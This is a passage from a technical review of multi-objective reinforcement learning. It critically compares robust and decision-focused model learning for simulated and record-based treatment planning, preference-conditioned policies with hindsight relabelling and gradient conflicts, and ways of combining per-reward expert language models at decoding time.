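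Step 4 is the hard one because a plan is itself the result of an optimization. At an optimal plan, the slope of the planner's objective is zero. When θ changes slightly, the plan must change just enough to keep that slope at zero, and the method calculates this change by solving a system of linear equations. Earlier work replaced part of this calculation with a crude approximation. Sharma and colleagues found that the approximation failed on their most complex task, a simulation of HIV treatment, and solved the equations more accurately.

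The later version of the method replaces the average return with the average Bellman error, which measures how far a policy's values are from satisfying the value-iteration equation under the true dynamics. The error is zero for an optimal policy, so the algorithm minimizes it.

Planning at every grid point can be slow. In the chemotherapy simulator, a planner designed for linear models took less than a second, while a neural network took about an hour. For the HIV task, a single network with 13 outputs handled all 13 weight settings.

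### Ranges that an expert can state

The objective needs a distribution of deployment weights, and Sharma and colleagues use an even spread over the range that an expert states.

The original designers of the chemotherapy simulator multiplied tumour shrinkage by 0.1 and drug concentration by 0.5 because these constants reduced tumours sufficiently in the simulated patients. The constants do not reflect how much different patients mind side effects. Once the rewards are on a sensible scale, a clinician can instead let the weight on tumour shrinkage range from 0.5 to 1, which covers all patients who care about shrinkage at least as much as about side effects.

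Stated limits become harder to interpret with more rewards. The HIV task has four: a low viral load, a strong immune response and penalties for using each of two classes of drug. Each weight could lie between 0.1 and 0.7. These limits cover only about 22% of all combinations of four weights, because they exclude every combination that gives any reward a weight below 0.1. An expert who approves each limit separately may not notice how much they exclude together.

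The 2023 version acknowledges that the right limits and distribution may not be obvious. It also reports tests with distributions other than an even spread around the training weight. In the chemotherapy simulator, the robust model did at least as well as the decision-focused one with every distribution tested.

### Results in the simulators

In the published tests on the two-dimensional world, the training weight was 1 and the range was 0.8 to 1. The robust model came close to the best return that any model with a single step length could achieve. The 2023 version reports results for a slightly wider range, 0.75 to 1. Each prediction error in the table follows from the step lengths and is the root-mean-square error in position after one move, for an agent that moves in both directions equally often.

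| Model | Step length | Prediction error | Return at the training weight | Average return over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused | 1.5 | 2.47 | 51.0 | 5.1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 3.25 | 1.75 | 50.0 | 125.1 |
| Robust | 3.5 | 1.77 | 50.0 | 126.6 |
| True dynamics | 1.5 and 5 | 0 | 51.0 | 154.9 |

Decision-focused learning reduced accuracy considerably. It gained one point at the training weight but lost about 120 points on average over the range. The robust model was almost as accurate as the maximum-likelihood model but scored almost no better. Both models predict that a move from 10 on the second coordinate goes past the drop at 13, so plans made with either one avoid that move. Ordinary fitting may be enough when the transition that matters for decisions is also a frequent one.

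The difference between the two methods was clearer on the other tasks. The next table gives the 2023 results, with the return at the training weight followed by the average return over the range of weights.

| Task | Training weight | Range | Decision-focused | Maximum likelihood | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 0.75 | 0.5–1 | 12.4, 8.0 | −12.2, −11.7 | 11.0, 10.1 |
| Chemotherapy | 0.25 | 0–0.5 | −6.4, −6.9 | −55.4, −50.6 | −5.4, −5.2 |
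| Car in a valley | 0.95 | 0.75–1 | −144.8, −158.3 | −140.5, −155.4 | −140.6, −144.0 |

In the first row, the robust model lost 1.4 points at the training weight and gained 2.1 on average. In the other two rows, it did better than the decision-focused model even at the training weight. Decision-focused learning optimizes return at that weight and uses models of the same form, so its search must have stopped too early. Some of the robust model's advantage in those rows may therefore come from easier optimization, since training on many weights can help the search get past a poor solution.

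The chemotherapy task simulates low-grade brain tumours treated with the drug temozolomide, and each month the policy decides whether to give a dose. The true simulator uses differential equations for three kinds of tumour tissue and the drug concentration, but the learned model is linear. In the later experiments, with a training weight of 0.75 and a range of weights from 0.5 to 1, Sharma and colleagues set the floor δ at 95%, 98% or 100% of the decision-focused model's return. Even when the robust model matched that return, its average return over the range was higher.

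The difference is clearest in patients who tolerate side effects badly. With four to six doses, the robust model's plans reduced the tumour's diameter by about 35%, compared with about 20% for the decision-focused model. For patients who could tolerate more of the drug, both models' plans reduced it by about 50%.

In the tumour simulations, the decision-focused model planned poorly at some weights below its training weight of 0.75. Its plans shrank the tumour by 50.1% at 0.75 and by 38.6% at 0.70, but by only 14.6% at 0.68. The reduction then rose to 18.6% at 0.50, although tumour shrinkage had less weight there. An exact planner would never produce this rise, because lowering a reward's weight cannot increase the best policy's return on that reward. The robust model's reduction fell from 49.5% at 0.75 to 48.9% at 0.68 and 39.8% at 0.50.

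The robust model's plans are more reliable than its linear coefficients. In the maximum-likelihood model, time since the start of treatment had no effect on the next month's drug concentration, given the current concentration and dose. The coefficient for time was −0.10 in the decision-focused model and 0.13 in the robust one. A clinician who read either of these models as a description of the drug would conclude that the body handles it differently as treatment goes on. However, the maximum-likelihood model produced by far the worst treatment plans, even though it predicts best.

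### Patients with low blood pressure

For the version published in 2024, Sharma and colleagues also used hospital records, taking intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure from the public database MIMIC-IV. They sorted each clinical measurement into two or three levels. The model is a table of transition probabilities between these levels. The planner could not choose treatments that clinicians had given in less than 3% of similar cases.

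No simulator can show what a new policy would have done for these patients, so the return has to be estimated off-policy from the outcomes of past treatment. The estimate gives more weight to patients whose clinicians acted as the new policy would have. For each decision, the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment is divided by the clinicians' probability of choosing it. A patient's weight after t decisions is the product of these ratios.

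These products make long treatments difficult to judge. If the new policy always chooses a treatment that clinicians chose half the time, only about one stay in a thousand will still match it after ten decisions, or about six out of 6,000.

Unlike the maximum likelihood model, the decision-focused and robust models also train directly on this estimate. They can learn to exploit its errors, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better care.

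By this measure, the robust model performed best both at the training weight of 1 and away from it. The decision-focused model's performance dropped sharply as the weight moved away from 1, while the maximum likelihood model's was steadier but low throughout. Sharma and colleagues considered a weight of 0.25 more suitable for patients in a coma because it rewards the recovery of consciousness, and the robust model also performed best at that weight. They also showed two patients, one in a coma and one not, for whom the robust policy chose the same treatment as the doctors at the point of improvement, but two cases are weak evidence.

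The learned table weakens the argument that simple models are easy to inspect. For stable patients who received no treatment, the robust model's predictions of the next blood pressure were the opposite of what the records showed on average. Sharma and colleagues explain that a patient's next state also depends on earlier states, which the table cannot represent, and that the robust model is trained toward whatever probabilities lead to good decisions. That may be sensible for planning, but a doctor who checks the table against clinical experience would have reason to reject it and could not easily tell a useful distortion from a mistake.

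In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues learn dynamics from hospital records by assuming that the clinicians' treatments were close to optimal and favouring dynamics under which this is true. This helps where the records contain few alternative treatments. They report better decisions in a test on patients with low blood pressure. However, a treatment can be close to optimal under some weights but not others, so a developer who wants to replan for new weights would also have to know which weights the clinicians had in mind.

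### What the theorem proves

Sharma and colleagues also offer a theorem in favour of the robust model. Let Q\* be the true optimal values at weights w, and Q̂ the values that a planner calculates with the model. Let ε_w be the largest change in one value-iteration update of Q̂ when the true dynamics replace the model's. The error in Q̂ has two sources: the wrong dynamics in the current step, which contribute at most ε_w, and the error carried over from the next state, which γ discounts. The largest error is therefore at most ε_w plus γ times itself, so

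largest error in Q̂ ≤ ε_w / (1 − γ)

The theorem gives this bound for the robust model at every w in the range. For the decision-focused model away from its training weights, the bound is γ r_max / (1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest reward in one step. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the robust model's bound is tighter, because its training reduces its errors across the range while the other bound is constant.

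A looser upper bound does not show that a model performs worse. The proof of the tighter bound does not depend on the training method, so the bound also holds for the decision-focused model, with that model's own ε_w. The looser bound comes from replacing this ε_w with its maximum. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the looser bound allows an error of 90, although no value can exceed 10.

Both bounds also concern the accuracy of the calculated values, but a model with inaccurate values can still recommend the best treatment, which decision-focused learning relies on. The robust objective also does not guarantee a small ε_w at each w, because it minimizes an average over the grid.

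Measurements provide some of the evidence that the theorem does not. Sharma and colleagues generated a random problem with 20 states and two actions, trained at w = 0.2 with a range from 0 to 1, and calculated the actual error of each model's values. Above w = 0.8, the decision-focused model's actual error was larger than the upper bound on the robust model's error, so the robust model was certainly more accurate there. At lower weights, the bound does not show which model is more accurate, so the comparison depends on the measured errors. Evidence about the quality of the plans comes from the returns measured in the simulators.

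### What the comparisons leave open

The robust model is trained using the deployment range, while the decision-focused and maximum-likelihood models are trained without it. The comparisons therefore show that knowing the range helps, but not that the robust model uses it in the best way. In the chemotherapy task, the other two models are at less of a disadvantage than it seems, because a developer who knew the range and trained at its mean would have used 0.75 anyway.

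A stronger baseline would use the same information to build several models or policies. Sharma and colleagues retrain a decision-focused model with the true simulator at each deployment weight, but only as a best-case comparison, because the simulator is assumed to be unavailable at deployment. They did not test a set of decision-focused models trained in advance at the grid weights, or a set of policies trained directly in the simulator, which the developer can use without limit during the learning phase. Optimistic linear support could choose the training weights for such policies, and no simplified model would limit their quality. The robust model would then be worth using only if it were easier to inspect or could handle weights between those of the stored policies.

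The reported results do not include a test in which the expert's range is wrong, and neither does the appendix of the later paper. The closest is a plot in the 2023 version that compares the models over several ranges after optimizing the robust one for weights from 0.5 to 1, but the text does not discuss the result. In the two-dimensional world, the method chose a step length of 3.5 whether the range began at 0.5 or at 0.75, so a moderate error in the lower limit would not have changed that choice. But that task has only one parameter, while the linear chemotherapy model has 28. The abrupt failure of the decision-focused model between weights of 0.70 and 0.68 suggests that a plan can deteriorate quickly at weights that training did not include.

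## Policies that take the weights as an input

A clinic that has no model to plan with and does not want to store many policies can train one conditioned policy, π(a | s, w), that takes the patient's weights w as input along with the state. In control tasks, w usually enters the network as a short list of numbers, while for a language model it can be given in the prompt. After training, the clinic can change the policy's behaviour by changing only w.

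A simple version extends Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. The network's output Q(s, a, w) is a vector. It estimates the total of each reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy for w. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw training weights w, usually once per episode.
2. Act for w, mostly by taking the action with the highest w·Q(s, a, w) and occasionally at random.
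3. Store the state, action, reward vector and next state s′ in a replay buffer.
4. Take a batch of stored steps and move Q(s, a, w) towards r + γQ(s′, a′, w), where a′ is the action with the highest w·Q(s′, a′, w).

The reward vector and next state do not depend on w, so the learner can use one stored step to update the values for many different weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common method, learns from episodes that the current policy has just produced instead of from stored steps. It normally uses each episode only for the weights the policy was given.

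### Envelope Q-learning

In step 4, the ordinary update for w consults only the network's predictions for w. It therefore misses good behaviour that the network has already found at other weights. Envelope Q-learning, by Yang and colleagues, searches over both actions and weights:

target for Q(s, a, w) = r + γQ(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* maximize w·Q(s′, a′, w′)

The score always uses the requested weights w, but the return vector can come from the network's prediction for other weights w′. In the dosing example, suppose the network has found policy B at the input 0.6, but its best prediction at 0.5 is still A. The ordinary update at 0.5 uses A's value of 5.0. The envelope update uses B's return vector, (7, 6), because it scores 6.5 at 0.5, so the network doesn't have to find B again at that input.

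Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update makes the weighted values converge to the optimum for every w, and that each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In practice, a neural network approximates the values, and the search covers a random batch of weights instead of all of them.

The optimal vector can jump when the weights w change slightly, which makes the vector targets hard to fit. Training therefore starts by penalizing errors in the whole vector and gradually shifts to penalizing errors in its weighted sum.

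The table compares the ordinary and envelope updates. Shortfall is the average gap between the policy's weighted return and V\*(w), as a fraction of V\*(w).

| Task | Measure | Ordinary update | Envelope update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Shortfall | 0.165 | 0.152 |
| Fruit tree with 64 solutions and six rewards | Shortfall | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Restaurant-booking dialogue | Average return | 2.38 | 2.65 |
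| Super Mario Bros. | Average return | 162.7 | 321.2 |

The benefit on Deep Sea Treasure was negligible, and the Super Mario results varied widely across five runs. In the fruit-tree task, an agent chooses a path to one of many fruits, each the best choice for some weights. Both updates were close to optimal with 32 fruits and did worse with 128. The envelope update needed fewer sampled weights per batch than the other update to come equally close to optimal.

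Yang and colleagues also used the trained network to infer unknown weights. They kept it fixed and searched for the input weights that earned the most under a single hidden reward. After 15 episodes on each of six fruit-tree tasks, the search put at least 75% of the weight on the right nutrient. In Super Mario, the right reward got the largest weight in only three of five variants, even after 100 episodes.

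### Which weights to train on

Many methods draw w uniformly from all possible weights, using a Dirichlet distribution with concentrations of 1. *GraphAllocBench* draws a new w this way for each rollout, a fixed-length stretch of experience. Uniform sampling requires no knowledge of the task, but it trains as much on a range of weights where a single policy is best as on an equally large range that needs several policies.

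It also almost never produces a weight of exactly 0 or 1, so *ParetoSlider* (2026), a method for image and video generators, replaces some draws with weights that use only one or two of the rewards.

A developer may instead have good reason to avoid extreme weights. *PROMO*, the method for a four-legged robot, keeps all three weights at or above 0.1, because a robot that gets no reward for following commands may never learn to walk. It draws x uniformly and sets each weight to 0.1 + 0.7x, so no weight can exceed 0.8 and training covers only 49% of the possible combinations. A user who asks for a weight of 0.9 depends on the network to extrapolate.

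CAPQL, a conditioned method that several later studies use as a baseline, draws weights from a cone around equal weights. This assumes either that the trade-offs of interest are fairly balanced or that the network will generalize to less balanced ones. If the cone extended 20 degrees to either side in the dosing example, w would range from 0.32 to 0.68, and nearly all the training would be for B, with only a little for A and C at the edges.

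*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* introduces GPI-LS and GPI-PD, which use the results so far to choose which weights to train on next. Both rank corner weights by the gain that generalized policy improvement (GPI) guarantees over the best known policy.

The clinic with fit and frail patients has stored the strong course A and the gentle course C. Both policies return 5.29 at w = 9/17, but GPI can already get 6.53 by matching the course to the patient. The guaranteed gain is therefore 1.24, whereas optimistic linear support calculates a possible gain of 4.24. Once B is stored, the guaranteed gain at the two remaining corners is zero. GPI-LS would still have to check them before stopping, but it would check any corner with a positive gain first.

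GPI-PD applies this to one conditioned network. It keeps a list of useful weights, regularly adds the highest-ranked corners to it, and draws each episode's weights from it. Each update uses the episode's weights and another set from the list, so that the network does not forget what it learned earlier. GPI-PD also learns a model of the environment and trains on simulated steps, mainly from states where GPI would improve the current policy most.

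The ranking depends on how accurate the estimated returns are, and a corner with a small guaranteed gain may have a large actual one. But unlike optimistic linear support, the method does not require each policy to be fully trained before it moves on. On Deep Sea Treasure, with 4,000 steps per round, GPI-LS quickly brought the largest regret close to zero. The 2022 method that used optimistic linear support ended up with a worse set of policies. Envelope Q-learning, which uses random weights, also ended up worse and varied more between runs. The comparison with Envelope Q-learning does not isolate the effect of the sampler, because the two algorithms also update their values differently.

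Methods that choose weights carefully can be slow. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) found that one such method, GPI-LS, could not finish any of their continuous-control tasks within five days.

Whatever the sampler, rescaling the rewards can change what the weights mean. GraphAllocBench divides each reward by the best value found so far, so the trade-off a given w represents shifts whenever training finds a new best value. In *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) study a method that scores each attempt relative to others in a group. They prove that normalizing the scores after weighting them preserves the requested trade-off, while normalizing each reward separately distorts it unless the scales are equal or only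 one reward counts. For example, if efficacy scores vary three times as much as side-effect scores, normalizing them separately makes a request for w = 0.5 act like 0.25. In the dosing example, the patient would get C instead of B.

### Relabelling with the achieved trade-off

Hindsight experience replay lets an agent learn from failed attempts to reach a goal. If a robot arm misses its target, the learner stores the attempt a second time, as a success at reaching the place where the arm ended up. This is valid because any place the arm reaches could have been the goal.

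Some researchers have applied the same idea to preference weights, replacing the requested weights with each reward's share of the total the agent obtained. If a patient asks for w = 0.9 and an undertrained policy obtains (2, 9), the achieved weight on efficacy is 2/11, or 0.18, so the learner treats the episode as if the patient had asked for 0.18.

In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand tested this on nine simulated tasks, mostly robots that walk, hop or swim. They used CAPQL, GPI-PD and two hybrids that swap either the update rule or the weight sampler. Each run lasted 150,000 steps, and most of the 36 combinations of task and algorithm had 16 runs with relabelling and 16 without.

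The usual formula is flawed because it sets negative rewards to zero before calculating the proportions. A reward for saving energy is often a penalty for using it, and so always negative, so relabelling never gives it any weight. On four tasks, this made 86–100% of the new labels useless. On a two-reward task with a four-legged robot, correcting the formula removed the harm entirely. The main results use the corrected formula.

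Relabelling still lowered the average return in 19 of the 36 combinations, made no clear difference in 16 and raised it in one. Bonin and colleagues express each change in return as a multiple of the standard deviation between runs. The changes ranged from −4.03 for GPI-PD on a running robot to +1.03 for GPI-PD on a four-legged robot with three rewards, where the average return rose from 108 to 124.

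Relabelling did harm with every sampler. It harmed CAPQL, GPI-PD and the hybrid of GPI-PD's update rule with CAPQL's cone sampling on five tasks each, and the hybrid of CAPQL's update rule with uniform sampling on four.

#### How coverage collapses

A relabelled step is still valid training data, because its reward vector and next state are real and the learner may use them for any w. Relabelling does harm by removing some weights from training. Even with perfect switching in the dosing example, the achieved weights would always be 1, 0.54 or 0.18, whatever patients requested. The range can be even narrower early in training. If a hopping robot keeps falling over after a few steps, nearly every episode gets a similar label, and the critic, the part of the network that estimates values, learns only about that trade-off.

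Several tests support this explanation. On a two-reward hopping task, relabelling a quarter or half of the steps did not harm CAPQL. Relabelling three quarters lowered the return by 0.49 standard deviations, and relabelling all of them lowered it by 3.48, so keeping the original weights on a minority of steps prevented most of the loss. Relabelling with uniformly drawn weights, which keeps the whole range of weights in training, had little effect on the two tasks where Bonin and colleagues tried it. Envelope Q-learning also reuses stored steps with freshly drawn weights.

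Noisy labels do not explain the harm. Calculating the achieved trade-off from all the remaining rewards in an episode, which is less noisy than using a single step, recovered only 7% of the loss. The critic's errors were also smaller on relabelled steps than on the original ones in 34 of the 36 combinations. It had learned the achieved trade-offs well at the expense of the others. Falling over made the harm worse for the hopping robot but was not required for it, since two robots whose episodes never end early were among the worst affected.

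Bonin and colleagues measure the damage from relabelling with abandoned preference mass, the share of weights at which a policy's return is less than 90% of the return without relabelling. Suppose a policy trained without relabelling switches perfectly among A, B and C, but one trained with relabelling always prescribes B. B earns less than 90% of V\* when w is below 0.29 or above 0.75, so the abandoned mass is 54%.

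Where relabelling did harm, the abandoned mass averaged 69%. It tracked the change in return more closely than the number of distinct trade-offs each policy offered did (rank correlations of −0.73 and 0.40). A policy can offer many trade-offs and still do badly at all of them. The abandoned mass and the average return come from the same results, so their correlation does not show what caused the loss. The measure also assumes that the user gets the policy's best behaviour for each w, so the faulty policy that reads its weights backwards would have an abandoned mass of zero.

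#### Mixing requested and achieved weights

The repair blends the two sets of weights:

w used = (1 − λ) × w requested + λ × w achieved

With λ = 0.25, a requested weight of 0.9 and an achieved weight of 0.18 give a training weight of 0.72. Even if every episode achieved 0.18, requests from 0 to 1 would become training weights from 0.045 to 0.795, which excludes the highest weights but keeps most of the range.

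Using the same λ everywhere, Bonin and colleagues reversed the harm in 16 of the 19 combinations and reduced the average abandoned mass from 69% to 6%. In the other three, the harm was slight to begin with. Mixing increased the gain from 1.03 to 2.42 standard deviations in the one case where relabelling had helped, but it made one previously unaffected combination worse. Another possible repair, rejecting relabelled steps with large errors, recovered only 62% of the loss on two of the worst-affected tasks.

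On most of these tasks, however, mixing only restored the return to about its level without relabelling. A developer who does not already relabel has little reason to start, except perhaps on tasks like the one where it helped.

#### A method that reported gains

Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They added relabelling to CAPQL and trained it for 300,000 steps on six robot tasks, with five runs each. Average return improved on four tasks, including a simulated humanoid, where it rose from 323 to 1,613. Hypervolume improved on five tasks but fell from 8.7 million to 6.0 million on the sixth, the running robot.

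This method is milder than Bonin and colleagues describe. They say it substitutes achieved weights directly, but it keeps every original step and adds relabelled copies. Some copies have achieved weights, while others have weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the requested weights, regardless of what the agent achieved. Relabelled steps make up 30–70% of each training batch, and an optional filter rejects labels that fit the outcome poorly. Bonin and colleagues saw no harm from relabelling up to half of the steps, so it makes sense that this method avoided a collapse.

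That explains why the method did little harm, but not why it helped so much. For CAPQL on the humanoid, Bonin and colleagues found almost no effect from either full relabelling or mixing. The longer training or the copies with nearby weights might explain the fivefold gain, but the published comparison is only between the full method and plain CAPQL. A researcher could test whether hindsight matters by keeping the nearby weights and removing the achieved ones.

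### Policies that barely respond to the weights

A network can also barely respond to w, even when training covers the whole range. De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose rank correlations between weights and returns, which can detect this. They tested each conditioned agent at 30 evenly spaced weight vectors. In the multiplayer battle game, the correlation was 0.74 for gaining experience, 0.52 for avoiding death and only 0.06 for attacking towers, so raising the weight on towers would have led to almost no change in the return from them.

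Even the best policy can have a correlation below 1. In the dosing example, perfect switching scores only 0.94 because its returns stay constant between breakpoints. If the clinic tested only weights from 0.7 to 1, the best policy would always prescribe A, and the correlation would be undefined.

With three or more rewards, a reward's return can also fall because the balance among the other weights has changed. A clearer test is to raise one weight while keeping the others in the same proportion to one another. An optimal policy's return on that reward then never falls, so a clear drop shows that training has failed at some of the tested weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that the design of the reward caused the negative correlation in Snake, but this test could check whether the policy caused it.

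In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use such a test on simulated humanoids with five style rewards, including energy use, arm swing and smoothness. They measure how quickly a reward's return rises with its own weight and how much the other rewards change at the same time, which they call leakage. But some leakage is unavoidable when rewards conflict. In the dosing example, moving from B to A gains three points of efficacy but loses six points of freedom from side effects, so even a perfect policy would score poorly on leakage.

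### Conflicting gradients and collapsed behaviour

Ambadkar and colleagues trace weak responses partly to the way PPO combines rewards. PPO calculates an advantage for each action, which measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but clips the update to limit how much an action's probability changes at once.

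The advantages for different rewards often conflict. Ambadkar and colleagues found that the gradients of different rewards opposed each other in 36–53% of training steps on continuous-control tasks. Adding up the weighted advantages cancelled as much as 60–65% of their total size.

Their method, D³PO, clips the update for each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards. It also adds a penalty to make behaviour change with the weights:

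(KL(π(· | s, w) ‖ π(· | s, w′)) − α‖w − w′‖₁)²

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the action probabilities differ between weights w and nearby weights w′. The penalty is zero when this divergence equals α times the distance between w and w′.

The next table shows the average return on three two-reward tasks after removing each part, with 1.5 million training steps.

| Task | Full D³PO | Weights applied before clipping | No diversity penalty |
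|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 511 | 287 | 383 |
| Four-legged robot | 314 | 271 | 309 |
| Hopping robot | 247 | 238 | 242 |

On the humanoid, removing either part left only one point on the front, so there was no longer a choice of trade-offs. The diversity penalty made little difference on the other robots. On the humanoid, penalty multipliers from 0.01 to 1 gave nearly the same return, but setting α = 0, which penalizes any difference in behaviour, reduced the return to 390.

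Much of the cancellation that Ambadkar and colleagues describe as a loss of learning signal is correct for the given weights. If an action gains four points on one reward and loses four on another, a user who weights the two equally has no reason to prefer or avoid it, so the correct update is zero. Ambadkar and colleagues also show that early and late weighting are equivalent when clipping is inactive. When clipping is active, clipping each reward separately can still pull a probability back after it has moved too far, whereas clipping the combined advantage can stop the update. The benefit may therefore come from more stable updates. D³PO also normalizes each reward's advantages separately, which can distort the requested weights in the way that Rownak and colleagues describe.

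The diversity penalty has a similar limitation. It encourages behaviour to change steadily with w, although the best policy may be constant over a wide range of w, as in the dosing example. It also does not specify the correct direction of change, which has to come from the rewards. A policy that treats high weights as low and low weights as high could therefore satisfy the penalty perfectly.

Huang and colleagues compared early and late weighting in two software frameworks for humanoid control, without D³PO's diversity penalty. In ProtoMotions, combining the rewards at the start gave an average return of 0.763, versus 0.572 for separate clipping. It also made each reward respond about twice as strongly to its own weight, but with more leakage. In MimicKit, the average returns were almost identical (0.769 and 0.771), but separate clipping covered more trade-offs. The best point to apply the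 weights therefore depends on the task and the implementation.

### One network or a separate policy for each w

A large enough conditioned network can in principle match a separate policy at every w, because it could store all of them and use w to select one. In practice, it has to learn many behaviours with limited capacity and training. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) points out that the best policy can also change abruptly at a breakpoint. A network's output usually changes smoothly, so it may blend the two policies near the breakpoint, but this loses little because they are almost equally good there.

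The most direct measure of the gap is regret, which requires V\*(w). Researchers can calculate V\* for small tasks such as Deep Sea Treasure and the fruit tree. Yang and colleagues' shortfall divides the regret by V\*, so it is unstable when V\* is near zero. If the clinic recorded side effects as a penalty, V\* would be zero at w = 1/3, and any regret there would give an infinite shortfall. This may be why one earlier algorithm had an average shortfall of 139.6 on Deep Sea Treasure, where a time penalty offsets the value of the treasure. The GPI-LS experiments report the largest regret over all weights, which avoids the division.

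For larger tasks, researchers have to compare the network with separately trained policies, and the result depends on how much training each one gets. Ambadkar and colleagues gave every method the same total number of training steps, which was 5 million for the robot tasks. The table compares the average returns of D³PO with those of the best other single-network method and the best method with several policies.

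| Task | Several policies | Other single network | D³PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, two rewards | 234 | 233 | 248 |
| Hopping robot, three rewards | 151 | 162 | 176 |
| Four-legged robot, two rewards | 134 | 216 | 398 |
| Four-legged robot, three rewards | 109 | 136 | 222 |
| Humanoid, two rewards | 354 | 367 | 556 |
| Building control, nine rewards | 3,440 | 3,310 | 3,500 |

This is good evidence that one network makes better use of limited data, since every episode can improve its behaviour at many weights. It does not show that the network matches the best that separate policies could do, because dividing 5 million steps among ten policies gives each only 500,000. A developer with a cheap simulator could train each policy for the full 5 million, which would be the right comparison for a clinic that cares more about treatment quality than training costs.

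A fixed policy can still outperform one that takes the weights w as an input, as ordinary PPO did in de las Heras Molins and colleagues' battle game. But the input did not cause the conditioned agent's shortfall, because an agent with the same multi-reward training and no access to w had a slightly lower expected utility (1.648 against 1.690). The shortfall must come from some other difference between ordinary PPO and the multi-reward version. A comparison between a conditioned network and specialists should use the same training method for both. Otherwise, readers may attribute a weakness to conditioning when it has another cause.

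GPI-PD can also close part of the gap after training. When a user supplies w, it applies GPI to the network's predictions for the weight vectors on its list. Suppose a conditioned policy wrongly prescribes B at w = 1 but correctly prescribes A at w = 0.8. If 0.8 is on the list and the predictions are accurate, GPI-PD will prescribe A at w = 1 as well, because A has the higher predicted value there.

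## Training one expert per reward and combining the experts

A conditioned policy has to train at many different weights. A developer can instead train only at the extremes, with one expert per reward, and produce every other trade-off at test time by combining the experts. In the dosing example, the clinic would train A and C and rely on some combination of them to behave like B.

### When the combination is exact

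The combination can be exact if each expert trains with the usual penalty for drifting from the language model's starting point, the reference policy πref. The expert for reward i then maximizes

E[rᵢ(y)] − β KL(πᵢ ‖ πref)

where y is a complete response and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

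πᵢ(y) ∝ πref(y) × exp(rᵢ(y)/β)

Training at weights w would give the same formula with w·r(y) in place of rᵢ(y). The experts can reproduce that policy without further training. With M experts, raising each one's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

π₁(y)^w₁ × … × π_M(y)^w_M ∝ πref(y) × exp(w·r(y)/β)

The powers of πref combine into a single πref because the weights sum to one. The experts' scaling constants do not depend on y, so they disappear in the final rescaling.

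Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) state in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* that every expert must be exactly optimal, with the same reference and the same β. If the first of two experts had half the β of the second, setting w = 0.5 would give the first reward an effective weight of 2/3.

Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference gives each a probability of 1/3, and β is 1. The last two columns are for equal weights.

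| Response | Rewards | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | One expert at random | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First extreme | 2, 0 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Compromise | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Second extreme | 0, 2 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The compromise has a weighted reward of 1.5, compared with 1 for either extreme. Picking an expert at random gives the compromise a probability of 0.35, because each expert gives one of the extremes a higher probability. The product of the experts gives it 0.45, the same as training at equal weights would.

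A weaker penalty widens the gap. With β = 0.1, each expert gives the compromise a probability of 0.7%, but the product gives it 98.7%. This happens because expert 1 still gives the compromise a far higher probability than the second extreme, and expert 2 gives it a far higher probability than the first.

This recovery depends on very small probabilities being accurate. If the compromise's log-probability is 6 too low in both experts, their product gives it a probability of only 15.5%. Each expert's own average reward would rise by about 0.003, so testing the experts separately would not reveal the error.

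### Mixing one token at a time

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so a practical method has to combine the experts' predictions during generation. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with multi-objective decoding. At each step, every expert calculates a log probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The method averages these across experts, weighted by w, and picks the token with the highest average.

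The experts must use the same tokenizer but can differ in size. At test time, every expert runs for every token, so three rewards take about three times the computation of one model. Experts that are small adapters on a shared model need much less memory than separate full models.

Shi and colleagues also bound the loss caused by imperfect experts. It is at most 2 exp(C) × L, where L is the largest error in any expert's log probability and C limits how far the experts are from the reference. L covers every response, including those an expert almost never gives, so it would have to include the error of 6 in the example.

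The token-by-token method is not exact even with perfect experts. In an example by Kurennoy and colleagues, two experts each generate a two-token response, and both give the first token a probability of 3/8 of being 0 and 5/8 of being 1. After 0, both assign equal probability to the two possible endings. After 1, each assigns a probability of 0.9 to a different ending. Multiplying the experts' probabilities for whole responses makes both first tokens equally likely, because the mismatch in endings after 1 lowers the products for those responses. Mixing token by token still chooses 1 with probability 5/8, because it picks the first token without taking the endings into account. *PoEM* (2026), which combines existing policies in a similar way, also treats the token-by-token rule as an approximation.

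Kurennoy and colleagues study a correction that generates several complete responses and records how much the experts disagreed along each one. It starts with the first response and goes through the others in turn, always switching to a response with less disagreement than the current one and sometimes to one with more. In the example, one comparison lowers the probability of token 1 from 0.625 to 0.531.

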